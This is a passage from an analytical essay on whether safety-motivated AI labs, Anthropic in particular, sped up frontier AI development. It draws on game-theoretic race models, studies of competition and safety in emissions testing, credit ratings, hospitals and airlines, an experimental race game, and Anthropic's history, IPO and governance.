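The last term is what Tan calls the saviour premium, the harm the player thinks it would prevent by deploying before its rival. Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, and the player gives its rival a 70% chance of being safe. If it gives itself the same chance, it will deploy once the AI is worth 14.3. If it puts its own chance at 75%, it will deploy at 6.7. At 80%, it will deploy even an AI with no commercial value. With the same 80% chance of safety, someone who counted both players' losses would wait until the AI was worth 62.5.

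The premium grows with *D*, so the people who most fear a catastrophe have the strongest motive to race. Tan cites Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as companies whose leaders have justified their haste this way, though these leaders cannot all be right that their own company is the safest.

A player who really is safer reduces the risk by going first, provided the rival would otherwise have deployed straight away. Part of the trap is that haste can erase the safer player's advantage. In Tan's model, the chance of safety after τ months of research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the lab's monthly learning rate. Suppose λ is 0.15 for a careful lab and 0.10 for its rival. After a year, the careful lab's chance of safety is 83% and its rival's is 70%. But if the careful lab deploys after eight months to be sure of winning, its chance is also 70%, so its better methods have let it deploy earlier but no more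 safely than its rival would after a year.

Founders are also likely to overestimate the gap between *q* and *q′*, because the most hopeful employees are the most likely to leave and start a lab. The saviour premium then gives these founders the strongest reason to hurry.

Tan's assumptions are strong. There are two players, the loser gets nothing, and each player makes a single decision at the end of the race. Tan had governments in mind as much as companies, and a company that comes second in AI can still make good profits. In the version where both players are equally safe, neither would gain by rushing if the loser kept half of the value.

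### Going slowly alone

A careful lab could try to avoid the trap by limiting its own speed. Gan calculated what happens when one of three labs does this and the others respond as best they can.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of its rivals | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if the same limit binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
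| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a lab that almost stops achieves only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. The lab's own reduction, from 75% to 57%, is still large, but it would give up most of its chance of leading the market. At the slower pace, each lab would gain by speeding up again, so Gan expects voluntary pledges to fail unless they bind everyone.

Rivals may slow down or speed up in response. When all the labs start out equal, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize Π is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, and speed up if it is less. With two labs that multiple is zero, so a rival always responds with some restraint. With three it is 3, the value in Gan's scenario, and with four it is 8. At the prize in Gan's scenario, a little restraint by one of three labs would not change its rivals' pace, but with four labs it would make them speed up.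 A spinout adds a lab, so it can weaken the effect of the restraint it hopes to show.

Publishing everything would work better in the model. If every lab immediately released its discoveries about capability, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan concedes that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign competitors. Anthropic's practice of publishing safety methods while guarding its capability research would not slow the labs in this way.

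### When pausing is stable

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about restraint, because the two firms in their model can watch each other and react. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*. Each firm's capability can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, and a disaster becomes possible when the leader's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

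The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but there is an equilibrium in which firms that are level keep to a safe pace. Between those limits, both outcomes are stable. With *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.9, both firms would prefer that they both go slowly, but each will race if it expects the other to.

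Danger therefore restrains firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in Tan's it makes no difference or makes matters worse. Tan's players face one last decision, so they cannot threaten to retaliate afterward. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can threaten to race if the other breaks the agreement. For moderate levels of risk, that threat keeps both firms to the agreement whenever both would earn more by going slowly than by racing. Which model fits AI better depends on whether the decisive step comes suddenly or as one of many releases.

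In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may wait for it, but only if safety is not too far behind. A new lab starts behind almost by definition, so it would race at first even if the industry ends up at a safe pace.

Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to keep. A firm that can hide a new model long enough before release can build a lead that is worth its rivals' retaliation. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, but with each added lab, the others would have one more lab to check for hidden progress. Independent evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the time that progress stays hidden if they were free to report how capable the unreleased models were.

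### Which assumptions favour a new lab

| Assumption | Effect on the case for entry | How well it fits frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary lab would have entered instead | Favours | Plausible after ChatGPT, less certain in 2021 |
| Only the most reckless lab creates danger, and labs fear catastrophe more than they want to win | Favours | Fits a flaw in methods that all the labs share |
| Rivals trust the newcomer to stay cautious | Favours | Poorly, while companies can rewrite their own promises |
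| Labs divide a fixed pool of resources | Opposes | Better for expert staff than for money |
| Each lab is a separate source of accidents | Opposes | Fits theft, or one company's carelessness |
| A head start largely decides who leads | Opposes | Depends on how easily customers can switch |
| Founders overrate their own safety | Opposes | Likely, given who chooses to leave |

Gan's results show that the risk depends heavily on how much a head start is worth. In the scenario, a lab with a one-year lead over two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. If a lead counted for half as much, the risk with three labs would fall from 75% to 49%, slightly below the risk with two labs in the original race. Making it easier for customers to change supplier could therefore improve safety as much as removing a competitor.

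Most of these models compare industries of identical labs. None of them includes a newcomer that starts with its parent's knowledge, takes some of its most cautious staff and then tries to change how everyone else behaves. Finding out whether real competitors respond as strongly as those in the models requires data, and experiments in which people play simplified races for money.

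## Measured effects of competition on safety

Nobody can count AI catastrophes, but economists have compared markets with more and fewer competitors in other industries to see how many polluting cars pass inspection, how many companies with good credit ratings default, and how many hospital patients die. Most race models predict that an extra rival lowers standards. The data support this prediction in some industries but not in others.

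### When customers want leniency

New York State leaves vehicle emissions tests to private garages. It fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't compete on price but can attract drivers by passing their cars. It has reason to do so, because a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

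The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. After they allowed for each car's model, age and mileage, the pass rate rose by about 0.09 percentage points for each additional garage within a fifth of a mile. Because only 7% of cars failed, roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead for each additional garage. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect, and further rivals seemed to keep raising the pass rate up to about the sixth.

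Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they have no customers to lose. These garages were not more lenient when they had rivals nearby. This suggests that competition, rather than some other difference between garages, explains why other garages with many rivals nearby were more lenient.

The effect also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's record of it, but this resets several self-checks that the car completes only after more driving. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks for cars from before 2001, but only one for newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and left that of the newer cars almost unchanged. Newer cars also have fewer faults to hide, which may explain part of the difference, but the slightly stricter rule seems to have removed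 most of the incentive to cheat that competition created.

New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Bennett and colleagues conclude that entrants lead a "race to the bottom", which their estimates support only in crowded markets. With no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was about one percentage point lower than an established garage's. New garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had more than four rivals, and the average number of rivals was 1.6.

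Carmakers have cheated on emissions too, and a study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* found that fiercer competition was associated with more cheating. The study used data on actual emissions because Volkswagen's cars could detect a laboratory test and behave differently during it.

Credit rating agencies face a similar temptation. Companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate the bonds, and a high rating lets the companies borrow more cheaply. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) could compare them.

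The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more market share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time. The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well as before, so the companies had probably not become harder to judge.

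Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that an agency protects its reputation because it expects that reputation to bring in profits for years. A new rival reduces those future profits, so the agency has less to lose by pleasing today's customer. If this is right, a comfortable lead can make a company more careful, and an AI spinout that takes customers from its parent firm gives the parent less reason to protect its reputation.

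The evidence on credit ratings is less certain than the evidence on garages. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave government bonds higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also reports that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

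### When customers see only part of the quality

In the 1990s the British government made public hospitals in England compete for contracts from local health authorities and some family doctors, mainly on price. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, found that hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates from heart attacks but shorter waiting times. Buyers could see how long patients waited but had little information about how well hospitals treated them. The researchers conclude that hospitals neglected the less visible aspects of care to shorten waiting times.

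The timing supports this explanation. In an earlier version of the work, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) reported that the gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when the government was promoting competition hardest. They also pointed out that heart attack patients need emergency care and do not compare hospitals, so care might have improved for patients who could choose.

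In the following decade the government set a fixed price for each treatment and, from 2006, gave patients a choice of at least four hospitals for planned operations. A hospital could now gain patients only by offering better or faster care. Two influential studies, by Zack Cooper and colleagues and by Martin Gaynor and colleagues, found that after these changes heart attack deaths fell faster where hospitals had more rivals.

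Later work with more data was less encouraging. In *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) followed almost 600,000 emergency patients from 2002 to 2010. They compared hospitals that had many rivals before the reform with those that had few. They estimated that the reform cut the death rate from hip fractures by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, though the plausible range runs from almost zero to twice that. They found no clear effect on deaths from heart attacks or strokes.

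Results got worse for planned hip and knee replacements, for which hospitals did compete. In *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020) measured how often patients returned as emergencies within 28 days. For a hospital with an average number of rivals, the reform raised that rate from about 5.7% to 6.3% after hip replacements and from 1.9% to 2.2% after knee replacements. The rate after heart bypass operations did not change. The likely reason is that the fixed price fell further below the cost of a hip or knee replacement than below the cost of a bypass, so hospitals lost more money on each extra hip or knee patient and had less reason to attract them.

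Even when prices are fixed, competition therefore improves quality only if customers can recognise better care and hospitals gain by attracting them.

### When failures are public and inspectors set the rules

The most reassuring evidence comes from American airlines. Until 1978 the government controlled their fares and routes, so they competed on service. Rose, an economist at MIT, describes the fear that the airlines' good safety record depended on this regulation. Once airlines had to compete on price, they might cut maintenance and training, which passengers cannot see.

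The accident record shows no such decline. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, there were an average of 6.3 fatal accidents a year before deregulation and 3.8 after it. Flying had been getting safer for decades, so the drop should not be credited to deregulation. But Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler looked for a slowdown in the improvement after 1978 and found no evidence of one.

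Deregulation lifted controls on fares and routes but left safety rules in place, and federal inspectors continued to enforce them. Airlines also had their own reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft and make the news.

Financial pressure may still affect safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, especially if they were small. However, a later study by Peter Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% that profits rose above or fell below the target, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. A small saving on safety can determine whether an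 airline meets a target within reach, but not when it has already missed the target badly or beaten it easily.

Another competitor could move a company into or out of that danger zone. For an AI lab, the comparable moment might be the last weeks before a launch that investors expect, when a few extra days of testing would make the lab miss its deadline.

### An AI race played for money

None of these industries involves a race to build a new technology first. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies in a small version of such a race.

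In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. When the race ended, the player who was ahead won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they were tied.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk, and losers faced none.

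The researchers had announced in advance that they expected players to be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. The rules may explain the first result, because a little recklessness carried little risk. If two players chose Safe throughout a nine-round race, they would split the prize. Either could have won all of it by choosing Unsafe once, with a 10% risk of losing everything even in the most dangerous version.

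The rival's last move mattered more. When a player was level with the rival and had last chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 80%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an Unsafe move. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded players' first moves. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were further ahead choosing Unsafe more often. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting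 them as causal.

A simpler explanation than fear is that players who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment, because losers faced no risk.

Each player had only one rival, so the experiment cannot show the effect of a third competitor. The players were online volunteers with a few minutes to play, who have little in common with a company's board, and their choices could not hurt anyone outside the game. The finding most likely to apply to real labs is that people match a rival's recklessness, since the escape clauses in the labs' safety frameworks allow them to do the same.

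### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

| Case | What buyers could judge | Who bore the harm | What firms competed on | Minimum standard | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Whether their car passed | The public | Leniency | Yes, but easy to evade for older cars | Harmful |
| Company credit ratings | How favourable the rating was | Investors | Favourable ratings | Weak | Harmful, or none |
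| English hospitals, 1990s | Price and waiting times | Patients | Mainly price | Weak for unseen quality | Harmful for heart attacks |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Some of the quality | Patients | Quality and waiting times | Weak for unseen quality | Mixed |
| American airlines after 1978 | Fares and crashes | Passengers and the airline | Price and service | Strict, with inspectors | No visible harm |

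The first condition is that buyers can observe safety and want it. Like the chip makers' customers, AI customers can judge everyday reliability, which competition may well improve, but not the chance of a catastrophe. Some of the protections they notice look like faults. A biologist may go elsewhere if Claude refuses to answer a legitimate question, much as a driver may if a car fails its test. Reports by independent evaluators could make more of the danger visible, but only to buyers who care about it.

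Buyers care more about safety when they would bear the harm themselves. Airline passengers make themselves safer by choosing a safer airline, but a company that chooses a safer AI lab gets almost no protection from a catastrophe, because other labs can still cause one. Labs bear part of the harm from their smaller failures through lawsuits, lost customers and resignations. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed what any company can pay, so even a strict liability law would leave most of the harm with other people.

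Frontier labs compete on both price and quality, but the quality that wins customers is mostly capability, which customers can test for themselves. A lab with a fixed number of researchers and computers therefore has a reason to move them from work that outsiders can't measure to work they can. English hospitals had the same reason when they shortened their waiting lists while more of their heart attack patients died. The comparison holds only partly, because some safety work also improves the product, as training with human feedback did.

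The fourth condition, a minimum standard, is the one governments can change most directly. California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own danger levels, so it sets a minimum for honesty more than for safety. New York did have a minimum standard for car emissions and enforced it with nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, after which it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still made garages more lenient wherever the test was easy to cheat. The airlines' record suggests that a strict standard can withstand much competition if inspectors can check the work itself.

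For catastrophic risks, frontier AI therefore looks more like emissions testing than aviation, but for failures that customers can see, it looks more like aviation. None of these studies measured the effect of a competitor that entered to raise standards. The nearest case is the rating of American insurers' financial strength, where A.M. Best was the main agency for decades. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found that ratings became more informative after S&P entered the market. S&P demanded more than A.M. Best did for a similar rating, and stronger insurers chose to get a second rating from S&P to set themselves apart from weaker ones.

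A careful AI lab could succeed in the same way if enough of its customers benefited from proving that they used a safe model. Banks and hospitals are the most likely candidates because they answer to their own regulators. They would need a safety grade that outsiders trusted, and it would have to cover the lab's most dangerous work as well as the product they bought.

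## Whether labs founded over safety sped up AI development

A new company that raises standards can still make an industry more dangerous if it speeds up the development of powerful technology. OpenAI's founders accepted that risk because they thought the technology was coming anyway. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public.

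### OpenAI and the fear of Google

OpenAI's founding announcement that December was milder. In it, OpenAI promised to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and argued that the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In private, the founders still worried about Google. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that the other founders shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one.

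Altman's argument deals with who builds AI first and leaves out when. A second serious competitor would probably bring the date forward.

OpenAI's effect on the pace of AI development is easiest to see after it released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, and by April 2022 it had trained PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3, but it had not offered the public a general chatbot based on either. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation.

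Google soon became less conservative. Its managers declared a "code red", according to *The New York Times*, and it announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Microsoft was investing billions more in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

Google's caution had commercial motives, but it kept chatbots off the market, and OpenAI ended that caution. OpenAI's effect on the underlying research is less certain. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, and PaLM shows that they could build very large models without OpenAI's help. OpenAI clearly brought forward the public release of chatbots and the surge in investment that followed, which paid for more research at every lab.

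### A lab with nothing to sell

Sutskever designed Safe Superintelligence to avoid this cycle. The company raised $1 billion within three months of its announcement in June 2024, and by April 2025 investors valued it at about $32 billion, though it had no product. A lab that releases no products gives rivals no launches to respond to, but it also has few ways to influence them, since they can't see its safeguards in use or lose customers to it.

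In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his company might not go straight to superintelligence as planned, partly because the work could take a long time and partly because he now saw more value in letting people experience powerful AI as it developed. He still liked being insulated from daily market competition. In its first 18 months the company probably did little to speed up or slow down AI development, apart from competing for researchers and money.

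### Anthropic's record, 2021 to 2026

According to 龙, Amodei envisioned Anthropic at its founding in 2021 as a safety research lab of about 50 people, and estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. Zarkesh writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company explained that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It had begun to offer Claude to customers only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

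Anthropic may have sped up the race despite its restraint. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot reached OpenAI in autumn 2022. OpenAI had planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4 early the next year. Its leaders decided to release one based on an older model first, and staff had about two weeks to get it ready.

If that account is right, the rumours brought the first popular chatbot forward by about three and a half months at most, because GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023. OpenAI might have hurried for other reasons too. But the episode shows a weakness in holding a product back, because rivals who know or suspect that it exists will prepare for its release, whatever the company intends. Anthropic launched Claude on the same day as GPT-4, when ChatGPT already dominated the market.

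Anthropic's plans and products soon seemed to conflict with the policy of staying near the frontier without advancing it. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had pitched investors on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In the pitch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which scored higher than GPT-4 on several standard tests. Some people in the safety field felt misled, because they had understood from Anthropic's leaders that it would not launch a model more capable than the best available.

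From late 2024, Anthropic released some important products before its competitors. That October it let Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the pointer and typing. OpenAI released a similar agent in January 2025. Anthropic introduced Claude Code, an agent that writes software, in February 2025, and OpenAI and Google followed with similar tools in April and June. The order of these releases doesn't prove that OpenAI and Google were reacting to Anthropic. OpenAI had worked on agents for years, and it led Anthropic by five months in releasing a model trained to reason at length before answering. But agents that write software affect the pace of AI development more than most products, because AI companies use them to build the next models.

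By February 2026 Anthropic had its Mythos models, which were unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Constantin reports that until June only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them, while Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay.

Amodei offered this as evidence of sacrifice, but it is also some of the best evidence that Anthropic sped up AI. If its lead was several months, a model as capable as Mythos existed several months before Anthropic's rivals would have built one at their existing pace. Waiting until June kept the model away from most criminals but did not undo the advance, because Anthropic could still use the model in its own research. Constantin adds that by October, Anthropic judged that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched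 Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay therefore covered about half of the eight months it took a competitor to come close in that skill.

### Zarkesh's case against Anthropic

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. The letter to former colleagues makes four charges.

The first charge is that Anthropic itself pushed the frontier forward. Zarkesh describes the company as first doubting capabilities research, then staying close to the frontier, and finally seeing it as desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Anthropic's own plans support the last step of this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its prospectus for investors as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and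 warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. The charge is strong for 2025 and 2026 but weak for Anthropic's first two years, when it mostly followed OpenAI.

Zarkesh's second charge is that Anthropic sped up Chinese AI through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason for China's progress in AI, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

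Anthropic is responsible for only part of that help. A company that could not copy Claude could try to copy an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's contribution depends on how much more the company gained by copying Claude. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so holding Mythos back may have slowed its imitators a little.

The third charge is that competition from Anthropic pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. This is plausible, given how quickly both companies responded to Claude Code, but OpenAI also had its own reasons. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later called the race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules, according to Fortune (2026). He could hold that view and still feel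 unable to slow down while Anthropic led in programming. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the hurry Anthropic caused.

Zarkesh's last charge is that "dogmatic and hawkish views" of its competitors and of China have led Anthropic to hamper cooperation. A company in the Saviour's Trap has to believe that its rivals are more dangerous than it is. Zarkesh thinks this belief also protects individual employees, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very painful to consider that their work may have done harm. Zarkesh fully recognised this reasoning only after leaving and having hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere in AI.

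According to 龙, the Amodeis still despise Altman and Greg Brockman, and Dario Amodei once called Altman and OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's internal chat system. During OpenAI's board crisis in 2023, a communications executive asked him to delete the message in case it leaked. But hostility can be justified, and Amodei had some reason to expect Altman to break another promise, because he had seen OpenAI accept an investment that, by his account, betrayed its charter. Zarkesh's stronger point is that it would hurt Anthropic to notice if OpenAI had changed.

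Even if all four charges are true, they don't establish that the world would be better off without Anthropic. The letter contains no estimate of how many months Anthropic sped up AI development by, or of how much its safety work reduced risk. Zarkesh gives the company "a great deal of credit" for its recent sacrifices, including delaying its next major training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. He asks Anthropic's staff to use their position differently and doesn't want the company to close.

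### Nine costly decisions

Amodei had already answered a similar critic, Nathan Calvin of Encode. On October 19, 2026, Calvin criticised Anthropic's response to the leak of an AI bill it had drafted for Congress. Of the nine complaints from Calvin that Mowshowitz lists, four concerned speed: an in-house team designing chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of that power to accelerate AI research, and a report that Claude now led 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Others concerned Anthropic's policies and its dealings with Congress. For example, Calvin thought the draft bill would override much state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system.

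Amodei replied two days later with nine decisions he had made in the past year, which he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The first column of the table lists them, and the second gives an assessment of whether each would slow the development of more powerful AI, a question Amodei was not directly answering.

| Anthropic's decision | Likely effect on the pace |
|---|---|
| Supported California's SB 53 and other state laws | Little, since SB 53 does not require anyone to pause |
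| Used very strict biological safeguards | None, because they limit what customers can do |
| Held back general release of Mythos | Slowed release, and perhaps imitation |
| Published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Amodei | Depends on whether governments act on it |
| Refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude | Little |
| Supported limits on chip exports | Slows Chinese labs |
| Refused to sell to Chinese companies | Makes distillation harder |
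| Published long safety reports | Little |
| Gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | None directly |

The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but it does little to answer the complaint about speed. Only three of the nine items would clearly slow anyone down, and two of those apply to Chinese companies. Amodei dismissed Calvin's four complaints about speed as ordinary business that came before his own call for a slowdown, but he agreed that Anthropic could have handled its dealings with Congress better.

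His main defence was that influence over rivals depends on being at the frontier. Anthropic had said more bluntly, after a White House meeting in September, that "you can't do safety from second place". CA23, a critic of the strategy, accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

Anthropic's history suggests that a lab can influence its rivals without having the best model. When Anthropic published the first safety framework, its best model was clearly behind GPT-4, yet OpenAI and Google soon published their own frameworks. The most widely copied practice in the industry spread while Anthropic was in second place or lower. A lab probably does need to be close enough to the frontier for rivals to take it seriously and for its safeguards to work on models like theirs. That supports keeping the policy Anthropic described in 2023.

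Another argument for leading is that a company in front can pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 takes this to be Anthropic's real intention, and expects its lead to be less than a month when it would need to pause. The plan gains time only if the lead is longer than the time lost by racing for it. Suppose competition from Anthropic makes a dangerous capability arrive six months early. If Anthropic then pauses for its one month of lead, the world still has five months less to prepare.

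### Growth, investors and the share listing

In the summer of 2023 Anthropic had 160 employees. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000, Nolan reports, and its shares had begun trading on the Nasdaq. At the end of the first day of trading, its market value was about $1.76 trillion.

Anthropic's growth has come with commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz, who puts the company's cash before the listing at $131 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company estimated it would keep about $117 billion from the sale of shares. The cash and the proceeds together cover less than a third of the commitments. At the rate of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, $16.8 billion, the remaining $550 billion or so equals more than eight years of sales, before any other costs. The payments are spread over many years, but Anthropic can make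 them only if it keeps growing quickly or keeps finding investors.

Some of Anthropic's investors also earn money when it buys more computing power. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with equipment and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Google invested about $10 billion. If Anthropic slowed down, both companies could lose money as shareholders and as suppliers.

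Anthropic's founders tried to protect the company from impatient investors. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might make some investors value the shares less.

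The voting rules give the founders more practical protection than the legal purpose does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains the main classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of the vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on most matters |
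| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Normally no vote |

The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. One special share gives them control of most votes as long as at least three of them remain in the company that holds it. If most of them can't agree how to vote, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

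These rules make it hard for shareholders to force Anthropic to speed up, but they offer less protection if the founders themselves want to. Anthropic's leaders moved the company to the frontier of AI development and withdrew the implied promise to pause before the public could buy shares.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to be the check on the founders. Its trustees have no financial stake and choose most of the directors. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he considers it a body for good governance more than for AI safety. In October 2026 its four members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes how a vacancy shortly before the listing left the trust with three of the six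 serving directors. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their personal motive for speed but doesn't remove it, because they still benefit if the shares rise. The company's public benefit fund, whose shares were worth about $70 billion at that price, also benefits if they rise.

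Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safeguards in place (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk warnings, against 15,600 in Facebook's 2012 filing. Such warnings protect a company from lawsuits, so their length is poor evidence of caution. The plans in the prospectus are more informative. Mowshowitz reads them as a commitment to admit outside evaluators, but to slow development only if the whole industry does so.

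The founders' letter in the prospectus describes a company founded largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. That purpose is close to the one they had in 2021, but what the company must do to survive has changed. A lab of 50 people could have decided to stop and explained why to a few sympathetic donors, while a company with $800 billion of commitments would have to renegotiate with its suppliers.

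### The world without Anthropic

How much Anthropic sped up AI depends on what its founders, and the people who paid for it, would have done otherwise.

In a simple model, having more labs means that the first one reaches a dangerous capability sooner on average. Suppose each lab would reach the capability at a random moment in a two-year period, with every moment equally likely and no lab affecting another. With *n* labs, the first reaches it after 24/(*n* + 1) months on average.

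| Number of labs | Average wait for the first to arrive | Time lost by adding that lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | – |
| 2 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 2 months |
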